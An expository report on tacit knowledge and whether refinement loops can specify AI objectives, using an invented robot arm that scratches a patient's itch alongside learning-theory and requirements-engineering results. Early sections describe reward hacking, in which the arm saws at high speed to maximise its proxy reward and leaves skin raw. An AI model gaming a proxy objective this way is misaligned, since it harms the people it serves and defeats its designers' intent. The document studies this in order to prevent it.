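# Can iterative refinement capture requirements that nobody has stated? Tacit knowledge and the specification of AI objectives

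## Tacit knowledge and the objection to formal objectives

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and common examples are riding a bicycle and recognising a face. Tacit knowledge matters to artificial intelligence because developers commonly direct an artificial agent (a system that chooses its own actions) with a formal objective, a statement of what the agent should achieve that a machine can evaluate. If nurses or editors can recognise good work but cannot fully explain what makes it good, a formal objective for their work will probably be incomplete.

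Some critics go further and conclude that no formal objective can contain what its designers want. One reply is that much of the missing knowledge is merely unstated, and that designers can bring it out with a refinement loop, a repeated cycle of drafting a specification, trying it, judging the result and correcting the draft. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. The literature on tacit knowledge is useful for answering that question, although most of it was not written about reward functions.

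### An invented example: the itch-scratching arm

The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital patient cannot move her arms but has full feeling in them. When her forearm itches, she says where, and a robot arm with a soft plastic fingertip scratches the spot.

The arm's designers write a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each step of an agent's behaviour. Theirs awards one point for every centimetre that the fingertip travels while touching the itchy patch, and nothing for anything else. One recorded run of the arm's behaviour from start to finish, here sixty seconds of sensor readings and motor commands, is a trajectory. Its score is the sum of the rewards at its steps:

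R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here τ is the trajectory, r₁ is the reward at the first step, and T is the number of steps. A trained rule called a policy converts the current sensor readings into a motor command for the arm. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training the policy. The arm makes many attempts, in simulation or on a dummy, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the policy to raise the average score.

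The designers want the itch to go away and the patient to be comfortable, but the reward they have written down counts centimetres of skin stroked. This written function is the proxy reward. Early in training, a better score does mean a better scratch, because an arm that misses the patch scores zero and an arm that strokes it scores more. Later, a higher score can mean a worse scratch. A nurse scratching at 10 centimetres a second for eight seconds, and stopping when the patient sighs, would score 80 points. A fingertip sawing back and forth at 60 centimetres a second for the full minute scores 3,600, forty-five times as much, and leaves the skin raw. Effective training will tend towards the sawing. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward through behaviour the designer does not want. The arm needs no cunning for this, because the training procedure simply raises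 the score.

Other forms of objective have the same weakness. The designers could write a program that grades a whole trajectory at once, or a logical formula requiring that the fingertip reach the patch within five seconds and never press harder than 2 newtons. That formula doesn't limit how fast the fingertip can move, because it has no clause about speed.

### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

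1. People who do valued work, and people who judge it, rely on knowledge that they cannot state.
2. A formal objective contains only what somebody has stated.
3. A formal objective for such work therefore omits part of what people value in it.
4. Training pushes an agent towards whatever scores highest, so where the agent can gain score at the expense of something omitted, it will tend to do so.
5. An agent trained on a formal objective will therefore tend to fall short of what its designers want, and better training will not cure this and may make it worse.

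The fourth step holds only under the condition that ignoring the omitted thing raises the score. The arm's reward function also omits the colour of the fingertip, but this is harmless because no colour earns more points than another. Force and speed, however, both earn points. The argument therefore does not show that every gap in an objective leads to disaster, only that gaps are dangerous where exploiting them raises the score, and designers may not know in advance which gaps those are.

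The second step is close to a definition, but an objective that a machine learns from examples or from people's judgements may contain things that nobody stated. A column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM describes a shift towards this kind of learning across AI. Early systems did well at tasks for which people had explicit knowledge, such as chess. Machines became competent at recognising faces and voices only when labelled data became plentiful, because people had no rules to give them. Its author also complains that the field has taken the lesson too far, and that developers now make systems relearn from data what people could have told them. That complaint applies to the arm, since the hospital's hygiene procedures, for instance, are already written down, and a designer who leaves them out cannot blame tacit knowledge.

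That leaves the first step, on which the objection mostly depends and which needs narrowing before anyone can assess it. A formal objective has to separate good results from bad ones, but it does not have to contain everything that a skilled person knows. A cyclist cannot say how she keeps her balance, yet a designer can reward a cycling robot for staying upright and let it learn how through training. The objection therefore needs cases in which people cannot describe the *standard* by which they judge the outcome, since being unable to describe a *method* is no obstacle in itself.

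### Two readings of Polanyi's slogan

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills such as swimming and cycling, which people perform with no idea, or quite a wrong idea, of how they do it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A swimmer attends to the stroke as a whole by relying on many small muscular acts. She knows those acts only through what they contribute to the stroke, and if she turned her full attention to them, the stroke would break down.

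He then extends the account to recognition, which bears more directly on the objection. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks but still have to learn at the bedside what the diseases look like. British police had 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features that a witness could combine into a likeness, but the result served only as one clue among others. Claus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of him walking about. In each case someone can make a judgement but cannot explain the grounds for it.

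Polanyi later summarised this in a slogan, "we can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor named it Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper on how far technology can replace human labour, and discussions of AI now use that name. The slogan is ambiguous as a premise, though. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether it has an unstated qualification, "at any one particular time", or whether it means *ever*. People may be able to put each part of what they know into words, though never all of it at once, or some parts may be impossible to put into words at all.

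The two readings differ in their logic:

- On the temporary reading, at every moment there is something we know and cannot tell at that moment.
- On the permanent reading, there is something we know that we cannot tell at any moment.

The permanent reading implies the temporary one, but not the reverse. At every hour of the night, at least one patient on a ward may be awake, even if no patient is awake all night. Similarly, if only the temporary reading is true, a list of requirements may never be complete, but designers could add any particular requirement it omits. If the permanent reading is true, there is at least one requirement they could never add.

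Polanyi's paper has passages that support each side. He grants that a motion study, in which observers break a skilled performance down into its movements, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He replies that this does not contradict him, because the performer already knew how to carry out the acts before the study and could not have told anyone what they were. This reply supports only the temporary reading, as does one of the experiments he describes. Psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. Yet the syllables could be fully described, and in a similar experiment some subjects did work out what was happening and avoided the shocks deliberately.

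But he also holds that motion studies are "always incomplete", because a learner who has mastered the fragments of a skill must still find the knack of putting them together. He adds that an instruction succeeds only through the pupil's intelligent effort to carry it out, so to this extent the teacher has not defined what the pupil is to do. This second point counts strongly against formal objectives. A nurse can follow the instruction "Scratch gently" by supplying what the words leave out, but nothing does this for the arm's reward function. The first point counts less against them because, as already explained about cycling, an objective does not have to pass on the knack.

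Georg Hans Neuweg, who writes in German, makes a similar division in his definition of tacit knowing, which Malik (2021) describes in *Tacit Knowing*. In Neuweg's weak concept, the person who has the knowledge cannot state it but an observer could, as when a physicist works out the laws that a cyclist obeys without knowing them. In his strong concept, nobody can state it in any circumstances. Malik places Polanyi with the strong concept. This fits Polanyi's wider view that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit understanding, but it does not fit his remarks on motion studies. Malik also leaves open whether better measurement might one day yield a complete account of any skill.

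Thornton's question is about *when* somebody could state a piece of knowledge, and Neuweg's distinction is about *who* could. A claim that a requirement is tacit is incomplete unless it specifies both. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend that whoever calls a piece of knowledge tacit or explicit should specify for whom and when. The patient may be unable to tell the arm's designers something that her nurse could tell them today, or that a force sensor could measure next month.

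### Collins's three kinds

Soler and Zwart were examining a taxonomy by Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science. It is the most useful one here because it sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it is unstated. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge, which he grades weak, medium and strong. Thornton reports that the grades measure how far each kind resists being made explicit.

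*Relational* tacit knowledge, the weak kind, is tacit for no deep reason. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers of the book, gives two ways in which it comes about. People may be keeping a secret, or one person may fail to mention something because he does not realise the other needs to know it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Such knowledge is easy to make explicit, "at least a bit at a time". Collins does not claim that anyone could make all of it explicit at once, which is roughly what a designer attempts when writing an objective once and for all.

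*Somatic* tacit knowledge, the medium kind, is skill held in the body and brain. People cannot exercise it by following stated rules, though science may be able to describe it and a machine may be able to reproduce it. Polanyi gave the standard example, a formula for balancing on a bicycle: the rider steers into a curve on the side towards which the bicycle is tipping, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. No human can ride by following this formula, but Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might, so he counts this part of cycling as less tacit than it looked. Thornton disputes this inference, arguing that what a robot can do does not change the way a cyclist knows how to ride.

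*Collective* tacit knowledge, the strong kind, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Examples include the rules of a language and what a cyclist needs to know to ride in traffic, but not what she needs to know to balance. Collins holds that the other two kinds of tacit knowledge are explicable in principle but that this one is not, "as far as we can foresee", because nobody yet has a scientific account of the social. He allows that some genius may produce one tomorrow.

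Neuweg's scheme only partly matches Collins's. His weak concept fits Collins's somatic kind well, since a physicist can state what the cyclist knows but cannot put into words. It fits the relational kind badly, because in many relational cases the holder could state the knowledge if asked. His strong concept is stricter than Collins's strong kind, because it rules out explication in all circumstances, while Collins rules it out only for the foreseeable future. From here on, *weak* and *strong* have Collins's meanings.

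Collins came to the subject by studying laser builders. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser, which laboratories in the United States already had working. The course page *Collins* quotes the findings from his book *Changing Order* (1985). No scientist succeeded using only written sources, published or otherwise, and none succeeded whose informant was a middleman who had never built the device. Even with an informant who had built one and talked freely, a learner was unlikely to succeed without a long period of contact, and some failed anyway. The scientists could not tell whether they had the necessary expertise until they switched the laser on. Thornton recounts that one of them already had a working laser and still had trouble building a second.

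The laser study supports the objection less strongly than it first appears to. Competent people with a well-defined task found written instructions insufficient, but at least one thing missing from those instructions could be written down. The laser's top lead had to be short because its inductance mattered. Early builders did not necessarily know this, and got it right by copying designs that had short leads. (Thornton doubts that anyone knew it at all at that stage, in which case it was a lucky habit rather than tacit knowledge.) Once somebody has discovered the point, a manual can state it in one line. Collins himself now says that a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, the weak kind, and that his earlier writings had conflated the three kinds. He does not say that all of it was relational, and the study covered one device in a handful of laboratories. Still, his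 best-known case of knowledge that written instructions failed to convey turns out to consist largely of the weak kind.

He also explains why he took so long to notice. While relational knowledge remains unstated, it looks and feels like the other kinds, and it has to be learned the same way, by spending time with someone who has it. The kinds also usually occur together. This is a problem for the objection, because critics generally support its first premise by pointing to experts who fail to say what they are judging by. That failure looks the same whether the expert has not thought to mention something or could never have put it into words.

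Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that Collins treats relational tacit knowledge as less theoretically interesting than collective tacit knowledge. For someone drafting a reward function, relational knowledge is probably the more interesting kind, because a question or a failed trial can quickly bring it out.

### What the arm's designers left out

The invented reward function lacks at least three things. The first is a limit on force. Any nurse on the ward knows that an elderly patient's skin tears easily. The nurse never mentioned it because she could not imagine that a person, or a machine doing a person's job, would need to be told, and the engineers did not know enough about skin to ask. This is a pure case of mismatched saliences. The nurse would state the requirement the moment she saw the arm press too hard, and the engineers could then add one line that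 subtracts 1,000 points at any step where the force exceeds 2 newtons.

The feel of a good scratch is harder to specify. The patient can say "there", "harder" and "no, not like that", but she cannot give the pressure, speed or angle, or say how they should change as the itch fades. Asking her more insistently would not help. This is mostly somatic knowledge. It is also a standard, not just a method, so the designers cannot avoid it as they avoided the problem of balance. But a sensor in the fingertip could record the force and speed of every scratch she liked or disliked, and an engineer might find a pattern in the recordings and write it as a formula, though it would mean as little to her as Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle means to a cyclist.

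Considerate care also depends on knowing whether the arm should ask before it touches her, whether it should carry on when a visitor walks in or when she has fallen asleep with her forearm still twitching, and how much asking is polite before it becomes a nuisance. The answers vary between wards and between families, and they will shift as people get used to machines at the bedside. Under Collins's scheme, much of this knowledge is collective. His own parallel is a master baker, much of whose work a machine can take over, except for judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. In a closer example, he describes a martial artist who could win a bout by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat. This would not be a right move, because the criteria for a right move are collective. Reinforcement learning researchers would call it a reward hack on the objective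 "defeat your opponent".

The bat example also shows how unsettled the classification is. "No weapons" is a short rule that anyone can write down once they have thought of the bat. A nurse could likewise dictate much of what considerate care involves: ask first, stop when she says stop, keep away from her face. Collins insists that all three kinds of tacit knowledge are aspects of nearly every activity, and he corrects a reviewer who had offered a master craftsman's skill as an example of a single kind. Requirements can be mixed in the same way. Some of "considerate care" is relational and some perhaps is not, and nobody can tell from the phrase how much would remain unstated after the nurse had finished dictating.

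The objection has weaker and stronger versions. A critic who points out that the designers forgot about force, or predicts that their second draft will forget something else, needs to appeal only to relational knowledge. A critic who holds that no draft could ever contain considerate care, however often people corrected it, relies on the permanent reading of Polanyi's slogan and on there being collective knowledge that no correction reaches. Many statements of the objection fall somewhere between these, and their wording seldom makes clear which reading they depend on.

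## How a refinement loop works and when it must succeed

The reply to the objection is that designers can uncover an unstated requirement by watching a draft fail. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much evidence a learner needs, contains proofs that simplified versions of this procedure must succeed, and some of these proofs also limit the number of failures along the way. The proofs rest on assumptions, any of which can be false at a hospital bedside.

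### One turn of the loop

The engineers building the scratching arm begin with a *draft*, the reward of one point per centimetre stroked. In the *trial* they train a policy on that reward and run the arm on a dummy. A nurse watches a trajectory and gives a *verdict* of acceptable, unacceptable, or better than another. She may add a *reason*, such as "it's pressing too hard". The engineers then make a *revision*, here the penalty for pressing harder than 2 newtons. For the *retrial* they have to train the policy again and recheck behaviour the nurse had already passed, because a new term in the reward can disturb it. They also need a *stopping rule*, such as ending after fifty acceptable runs in a row.

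A reason for the rejection helps the engineers find the fault, because without one they have to guess whether the problem was force, speed, duration or something they haven't measured. But people who cannot explain their judgements can still give verdicts, so the case for refinement as an answer to tacit knowledge depends heavily on how well a loop can work with verdicts alone.

A turn of the loop repairs a gap only under four conditions:

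- *Exposure*: the failure occurs in a trial.
- *Recognition*: someone sees that it is a failure.
- *Expression*: the designers can write the correction in the specification's language.
- *Stability*: the standard stays put while the loop runs.

This division is specific to this report, although the theorems below assume each of the four in some form.

### Ten possible requirements

Suppose the engineers have a list of ten possible requirements, each precise enough for a program to check. The arm might have to limit its force, limit its speed, stop after a set time, keep away from the face, ask before touching, stop when told, stop if the patient falls asleep, keep off broken skin, pause when a visitor comes in, and clean its fingertip first. A patient may need any combination of these, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate specifications. A behaviour is acceptable if it breaks none of the requirements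 the patient needs. Unknown to the engineers, this patient needs four: the limits on force, speed and time, and stopping when told.

If the nurse gives reasons, the loop needs at most four repairs. The engineers start with an empty draft. At each failure, the nurse names one requirement that the patient needs and the arm has just broken, and the engineers add it to the draft. The retrained arm no longer breaks that requirement, so she has to name a new one at the next failure. In general, the number of repairs cannot exceed the number of requirements missing from the first draft. This assumes that every reason is correct and on the list, and that training produces a policy that avoids the penalized behavior.

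Bare verdicts carry less information. Suppose the first trial breaks five of the ten requirements and the nurse says only "unacceptable". The engineers then know that the patient needs at least one of those five, which rules out the 32 candidates that contain none of them and leaves 992. If she had said "acceptable", only those 32 would have remained.

A good strategy exploits this asymmetry. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studies a learner that meets a sequence of cases, predicts a yes-or-no answer to each, and then finds out whether the prediction was correct. In this mistake-bound model, the measure of success is the largest number of wrong predictions that the learner could make on any sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. If computing time is no object, the *halving algorithm* does well. It keeps a list of all candidates that agree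 with every verdict so far, and for each new case it predicts whatever the majority of them imply. When the prediction is wrong, at least half the list was wrong too, and the algorithm strikes those candidates off. The true specification never comes off the list, because it never disagrees with a verdict. A list of N candidates can therefore suffer only so many halvings:

number of mistakes ≤ log₂ N

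For 1,024 candidates the limit is ten.

The engineers would not have to store the whole list. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows how to run the same majority vote on formulas that join conditions with "and", as the ten requirements do. The draft starts with all ten. Every mistake is then a behaviour that the draft forbids but the nurse accepts, and the engineers delete every requirement that the behaviour broke. Each mistake removes at least one requirement, so there can be at most ten mistakes, and for this patient at most six, because the four requirements she needs are never deleted. No strategy has a worst case below ten mistakes, because if ten behaviours each break a different single requirement, then whatever the learner predicts about them, some candidate makes all ten predictions wrong.

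In these results, a specification sorts behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas a reward function scores them. The results apply most directly to requirements that work as prohibitions. Judgements of better and worse have separate guarantees, called regret bounds, which belong under learning from preferences.

### What the count depends on

The logarithm is an upper limit on the number of mistakes, and the actual number depends on how the candidates relate to one another. Littlestone gives examples of both extremes. Suppose the engineers know that there is a maximum acceptable force but not which of 1,024 settings it is. An adversary can force ten mistakes by always testing the middle of the remaining range. Suppose instead that exactly one of 1,024 gestures is acceptable. The learner can predict "unacceptable" until a verdict contradicts it, and that single mistake identifies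 the gesture.

With the same 1,024 gestures, finding the right one can also take 1,023 failed drafts. Angluin shows that this happens when every draft has to be one of the candidates, so the engineers must propose "it is gesture 1", then "it is gesture 2", and so on. Each refusal may eliminate only one gesture. The faster strategy used a draft that accepted nothing, which was not one of the candidates. A specification language that lets designers write the final answer may therefore still make it slow to find, if it doesn't also let them write useful intermediate drafts.

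A learner can handle a long list of possible requirements with few mistakes if only a few of them matter. Littlestone's main algorithm, Winnow, gives each feature a weight, doubles the weights of the features present when it wrongly predicts "no", and sets them to zero when it wrongly predicts "yes". If only k of n possible features matter, and any one of them is enough to make a behaviour unacceptable, Winnow with a suitable threshold makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes. For 10,000 possible requirements of which the patient needs five, that is 134. If the teacher also gives reasons, the bound need not depend on the number of features. In *discriminative feature feedback*, the teacher responds to each mistake with the right answer and a feature that separates the case from one the learner had confused it with. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*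 (2022) describes an earlier algorithm that keeps mistakes to the order of m², where m is the number of groups into which the cases fall. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) extends the approach to teachers who sometimes err, with bounds that still do not depend on the number of features.

Letting the learner choose test cases can also help. Some requirements concern the order of events, for example that the arm asks, waits for an answer, touches, and stops at the word "stop". A finite-state machine, which reads events one at a time and ends in an accepting or rejecting state, can often check such a rule. The sets of sequences that these machines accept are called regular languages. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced a learner that uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given sequence is acceptable.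 An equivalence query proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a sequence on which the rule gives the wrong answer. The number of queries this learner needs to find the exact rule grows polynomially with the size of the smallest correct machine and the length of the counterexamples. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports that no method can find the exact rule in polynomial time from counterexamples alone. The nurse should therefore answer questions of the form "would it be all right if…?" as well as comment on failures.

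Each draft is an equivalence query, and a failed draft counts as a wrong prediction, with the failure as its counterexample. Littlestone proves that a learner that makes at most M mistakes needs at most M + 1 equivalence queries. With M equal to ten, the engineers would submit at most eleven drafts, the last of which the nurse confirms.

### Unlimited candidates, and knowing when to stop

Unlike the ten-requirement example, real standards may not be finite. E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper on language learning supplied a weaker definition of success for infinite collections, called *identification in the limit*. Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that the learner receives an endless stream of evidence and keeps revising its guess. It succeeds if the guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct. The learner doesn't have to know when this has happened, so the guarantee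 doesn't include a rule for when to stop.

Gold proved that even this can be impossible when the learner sees only good examples. Suppose the standard is either "at most n strokes in a session", for some whole number n, or "any number of strokes", and the engineers see only sessions that the patient liked. An adversary shows them sessions of one stroke until they guess a limit of one, then adds sessions of two strokes until they guess two, and so on. If they keep raising the limit, they never settle on an answer. If they stop at some limit, the true limit may be one higher, and if they guess "any number", the true limit may be the highest number shown so far. Every strategy therefore fails for at least one of these standards. The engineers can succeed if they also see sessions that the patient rejects. They guess "any number" until she rejects a session, and if she rejects one of forty strokes,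 only the limits below forty remain.

Gold's theorem applies to collections of possible standards. Johnson points out that no single language is unlearnable in Gold's sense, since a learner that always guesses that language would be right. An infinite collection can also be learnable. If no two of its languages share a sentence, the first sentence the learner sees identifies the language. Critics of formal objectives therefore cannot use the theorem to show that considerate care, taken by itself, is impossible to specify.

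Software engineers use a close relative of the refinement loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner proposes a program, a verifier searches for an input on which it fails, and the learner looks for a new program that handles that input and all the earlier ones. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes this as an iterative repair process. The loop must end if there are finitely many candidate programs and each answer from the verifier adds new information, but it may not end if there are infinitely many candidates.

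In the usual version of the loop, the verifier checks the program against a formal specification. The arm's engineers are still looking for that specification, and a nurse takes the verifier's place. Jha and Seshia distinguish a correctness query, which always produces a counterexample if the proposal is wrong, from a counterexample query, which may not. A nurse who watches some runs and sees no fault has answered only a counterexample query, so the loop may stop while the proposal is still wrong.

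Angluin similarly wrote in 1988 that it may be unreasonable to expect a domain expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and that random testing may be a practical substitute. If a draft gives the wrong answer on more than a share ε of cases, the chance that it passes q random cases is at most (1 − ε)^q. With ε at 1 per cent and 300 runs, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Watching 300 one-minute runs would take the nurse five hours. Each new draft adds another chance of accepting a bad one, so Angluin's procedure tests later drafts on more cases than earlier ones. The guarantee also covers only cases drawn from the same source as the tests, so 300 runs on a dummy give no assurance about visitors.

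### When the failure never occurs

Littlestone's bound still holds without exposure, but it is less reassuring. If the arm makes two of its ten possible mistakes in trials, it may still make as many as eight on the ward. Exact identification is no longer guaranteed, because it requires a counterexample to every wrong draft.

Training helps refinement in a way that is underrated, because the same optimisation that produces reward hacking also exposes loopholes that no engineer would have thought to test. An effective optimiser makes a bad specification fail early and visibly. The sawing fingertip would probably turn up in the first trial, while the arm is still working on a dummy.

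However, the search covers only failures that increase the reward. An arm that gets no extra reward for scratching a sleeping patient may never do so in training, and then do it by chance on the ward. The simulator also limits the search, and Jha and Seshia's comparison of counterexamples suggests that the length of the trials does too. Engineers in industry often simulate a system only for as long as the runs they already know to be good. Jha and Seshia prove that a learner with unlimited memory can find strictly fewer programs from counterexamples restricted in this way than from unrestricted ones. A sixty-second trial will not reveal skin damage that builds up over a week of sessions.

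A limit that is too strict is even harder to detect. Suppose the 2-newton limit is too low and the patient would have liked a firmer scratch. The optimiser avoids the penalty, so the arm never presses harder and nobody finds out. Learning theorists call this problem *apple tasting*, because the only way to learn whether an apple is good is to eat it. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter. Users see and report the spam it lets through, but they rarely look at the genuine messages it discards.

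The strategy of starting with all ten requirements has this problem, because its only mistakes are refusals of something acceptable. It achieves its bound only if the nurse also judges behaviours that the draft forbids. In the ten-requirement example, the engineers could get round this by trying every combination of broken requirements once, which takes 1,024 trials. This doesn't work for richer collections. If there is an unlimited supply of gestures and only one is acceptable, a learner that gets a verdict on every case makes one mistake. For a learner that gets verdicts only on the gestures it tries, Chase and Mehalel describe a strategy that tries a gesture only after refusing it √T times, where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, it could make up to 100 wrong refusals and 100 failed trials. For collections that they class as hard, mistakes must grow at roughly this square-root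 rate, so they have no fixed limit.

Choosing what to try recovers some of the loss. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner decide the order in which it takes the cases, much as a company decides which applicants to interview. They find exactly four possibilities, depending on the collection of candidates. The number of mistakes stays constant, grows without limit but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, or grows in proportion to the number of cases however carefully the learner chooses. The logarithmic possibility does not arise when the environment picks the order.

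### When the verdict, the vocabulary or the standard fails

Recognition fails when the judge misses a fault in front of her. The nurse may watch on video, where reddened skin doesn't show, and pass a run in which the arm pressed at 4 newtons. The engineers, working down from ten requirements, then delete the force limit, and the procedure never puts it back. One wrong verdict has removed the true specification from the list. Jha and Seshia rule this out by assuming that every answer is correct. Chase and Mehalel allow the best candidate to disagree with k of the verdicts, and for the easiest collections the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to k. This tolerance is of limited use because a mistake in their sense is a disagreement with the verdicts given. If the nurse always misses redness, a loop that learns perfectly from her verdicts will accept the same faulty runs she does.

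Expression fails when the specification has no term for what matters. Suppose two runs are identical on all ten checks, but one passes over a bruise and hurts. The patient rejects that run and accepts the other. Every candidate treats the two runs alike, so every candidate is wrong about one of them and will be wrong again whenever the situation recurs. Halving requires the true specification to be on the initial list, and here it was not. Angluin calls the choice of description language crucial to success, then assumes that the language can express the target. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* make the same assumption by supposing that the learner knows the alphabet, which for the arm would be the list of events that can occur.

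Adding the missing term is easy once someone has thought of it. A button or a spoken word could let the patient report pain, and an eleventh requirement, "stop at pain", would raise the number of candidates to 2,048 and the limit on mistakes to eleven. But the theorems don't provide a way to think of the missing term. They also don't establish whether any vocabulary could express a standard embodied in a society's practices.

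Stability fails when the standard changes. Littlestone assumes a single correct function for the entire sequence of cases. But the patient may want the arm to ask before every touch in the first week and find the asking a nuisance by the second month. If the engineers know when her standard has changed, they can start again with a full list and make up to ten more mistakes each time. Three changes would raise the limit from ten mistakes to forty. If they don't know, they will be trying to fit one specification to verdicts based on two different standards.

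A wrong verdict, a missing term or a change in the judge's standard can each leave no candidate that agrees with everything the judge has said. Engineers then know that there is a fault, but not which one. They might replay an old run to see whether the nurse repeats her verdict and, if she does, look for a difference between runs that the specification treats as identical. They get no such warning about a failure that never occurs in the runs.

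### The harm and the timing of mistakes

Even when all four conditions hold, a limit of ten mistakes doesn't limit how bad each one will be, and ten torn forearms would be far worse than ten needless pauses. The two strategies for the ten requirements lead to different kinds of mistakes. Starting from an empty draft and adding requirements for stated reasons takes at most four repairs for this patient, but each follows a run in which the arm did something wrong. Starting from the full list may take six, each after a run in which the arm was too cautious. The engineers might prefer the empty draft when the arm is working on a dummy, but they should prefer the full list when it is working on a patient.

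The limit on mistakes also doesn't determine when they happen. Because an adversary may choose the cases, Littlestone writes, "we cannot say how early the learner will make the mistakes". The same easy case could repeat for a year before a new one arrives. A long period without mistakes may therefore mean that the loop has converged, or only that it hasn't met a new case.

Most guarantees of this kind assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop that assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their learner tries to maximise the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe, and it may ask a mentor a limited number of questions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same kind of model and writes that overall chance as a product of the chances at each step, so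 an arm that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either question the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a collection that is learnable in the ordinary sense, their algorithm's shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero over time.

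## Drawing out unstated requirements in software projects

Software developers face unstated requirements whenever they build something for people whose work they do not know. *Requirements engineering* is the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do, usually by having an analyst question a customer. Its practitioners treat tacit knowledge as an everyday cause of faulty requirements and have several ways of exposing it. Gacitua, Ma and colleagues complained in *Making Tacit Requirements Explicit* (2010) that developers do not apply these methods universally. The evidence on the methods comes from people who forget things, use words loosely and change their minds, behaviour that the theorems on refinement mostly assume does not occur.

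### Unknown knowns

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Requirements engineers added the combination he left out, the *unknown known*. This is relevant knowledge that the customer has but does not pass on, and that the analyst does not suspect exists.

A customer may leave such knowledge unstated for any of four reasons, all of which could arise on the ward with the scratching arm. She may keep it back on purpose, expecting some advantage, as a nurse who fears for her job might say nothing about the shortcuts she takes. She may not realise that it is worth mentioning, just as nobody mentioned the limit on force because it seemed too obvious. She may try to explain it and fail, as the patient did when asked to describe a good scratch. Or she may not know that she knows it, like a nurse who always warms her hands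 first but has never noticed that she does. The first two cases belong to Collins's relational kind of tacit knowledge, and only the last two look much like Polanyi's. They also need different remedies, since trust may bring out a secret but will not help a patient who lacks the words.

Gervasi and colleagues turned this into a framework, which Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, adapted to conversations between a customer and an analyst. It applies four tests to a piece of information:

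- *Relevant*: the information matters to the system under discussion.
- *Accessible*: a person can use it in reasoning, acting or deciding. The customer may pass this test while the analyst fails it.
- *Expressible*: the customer can express it through a given piece of speech.
- *Articulated*: the customer did express it in that piece of speech.

Ferrari and colleagues then define tacit knowledge in these terms. The customer articulates some information k, which is linked in her mind to further information k\*:

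tacit(k\*) = relevant(k\*) ∧ accessible to the customer(k\*) ∧ ¬expressible(k\*) ∧ articulated(k) ∧ ¬accessible to the analyst(k\*)

One customer, an art historian, said that he attributes paintings to artists by the "connoisseurship method". The analyst had never heard of the method, so he asked what the procedure was, and the historian explained it.

"Not expressible" is a weaker condition here than it sounds, because it applies to one piece of speech. A customer may get across in her next sentence what she could not in the last. The definition therefore captures the temporary reading of Polanyi's slogan, on which people cannot tell everything at once. In their prose, Ferrari and colleagues go further and describe unknown knowns as information that the customer can in principle express. Successes in eliciting tacit knowledge in this sense are evidence against inferring from an expert's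 silence that the knowledge is beyond words, but they are not evidence against the permanent reading.

### Asking, and noticing misunderstandings

Interviews work best for drawing out knowledge that the customer has not thought to mention. But analysts cannot ask directly about something they do not suspect. Ferrari and colleagues found that analysts could often tell from misunderstandings where to ask.

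One of the researchers played the analyst in 34 simulated interviews. The customers were 11 experts in fields such as agronomy, medicine and literature, and 7 software engineers, and each brought ideas for software they would like to have. The analyst noted every remark that struck him as ambiguous, 232 in all. The researchers sorted these by how his understanding had failed: he found no meaning, found only a meaning that clashed with what he already believed, found several acceptable meanings, or settled on the wrong meaning.

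A clash could reveal a goal the customer had never stated. One customer wanted to know both how long he would wait for his bus and where the bus was. The analyst could not see why anyone who knew the waiting time would also need the position. The customer explained that he wanted to tell a distant bus from one stuck in traffic, because he would travel some other way if the bus was stuck.

The researchers judged that 91 per cent of the ambiguous remarks from software engineers, and 96 per cent of those from domain experts, led to something previously tacit or unknown to both sides. The engineers' remarks mostly led to requirements (59 per cent of remarks), and the domain experts' mostly to facts about their field (61 per cent).

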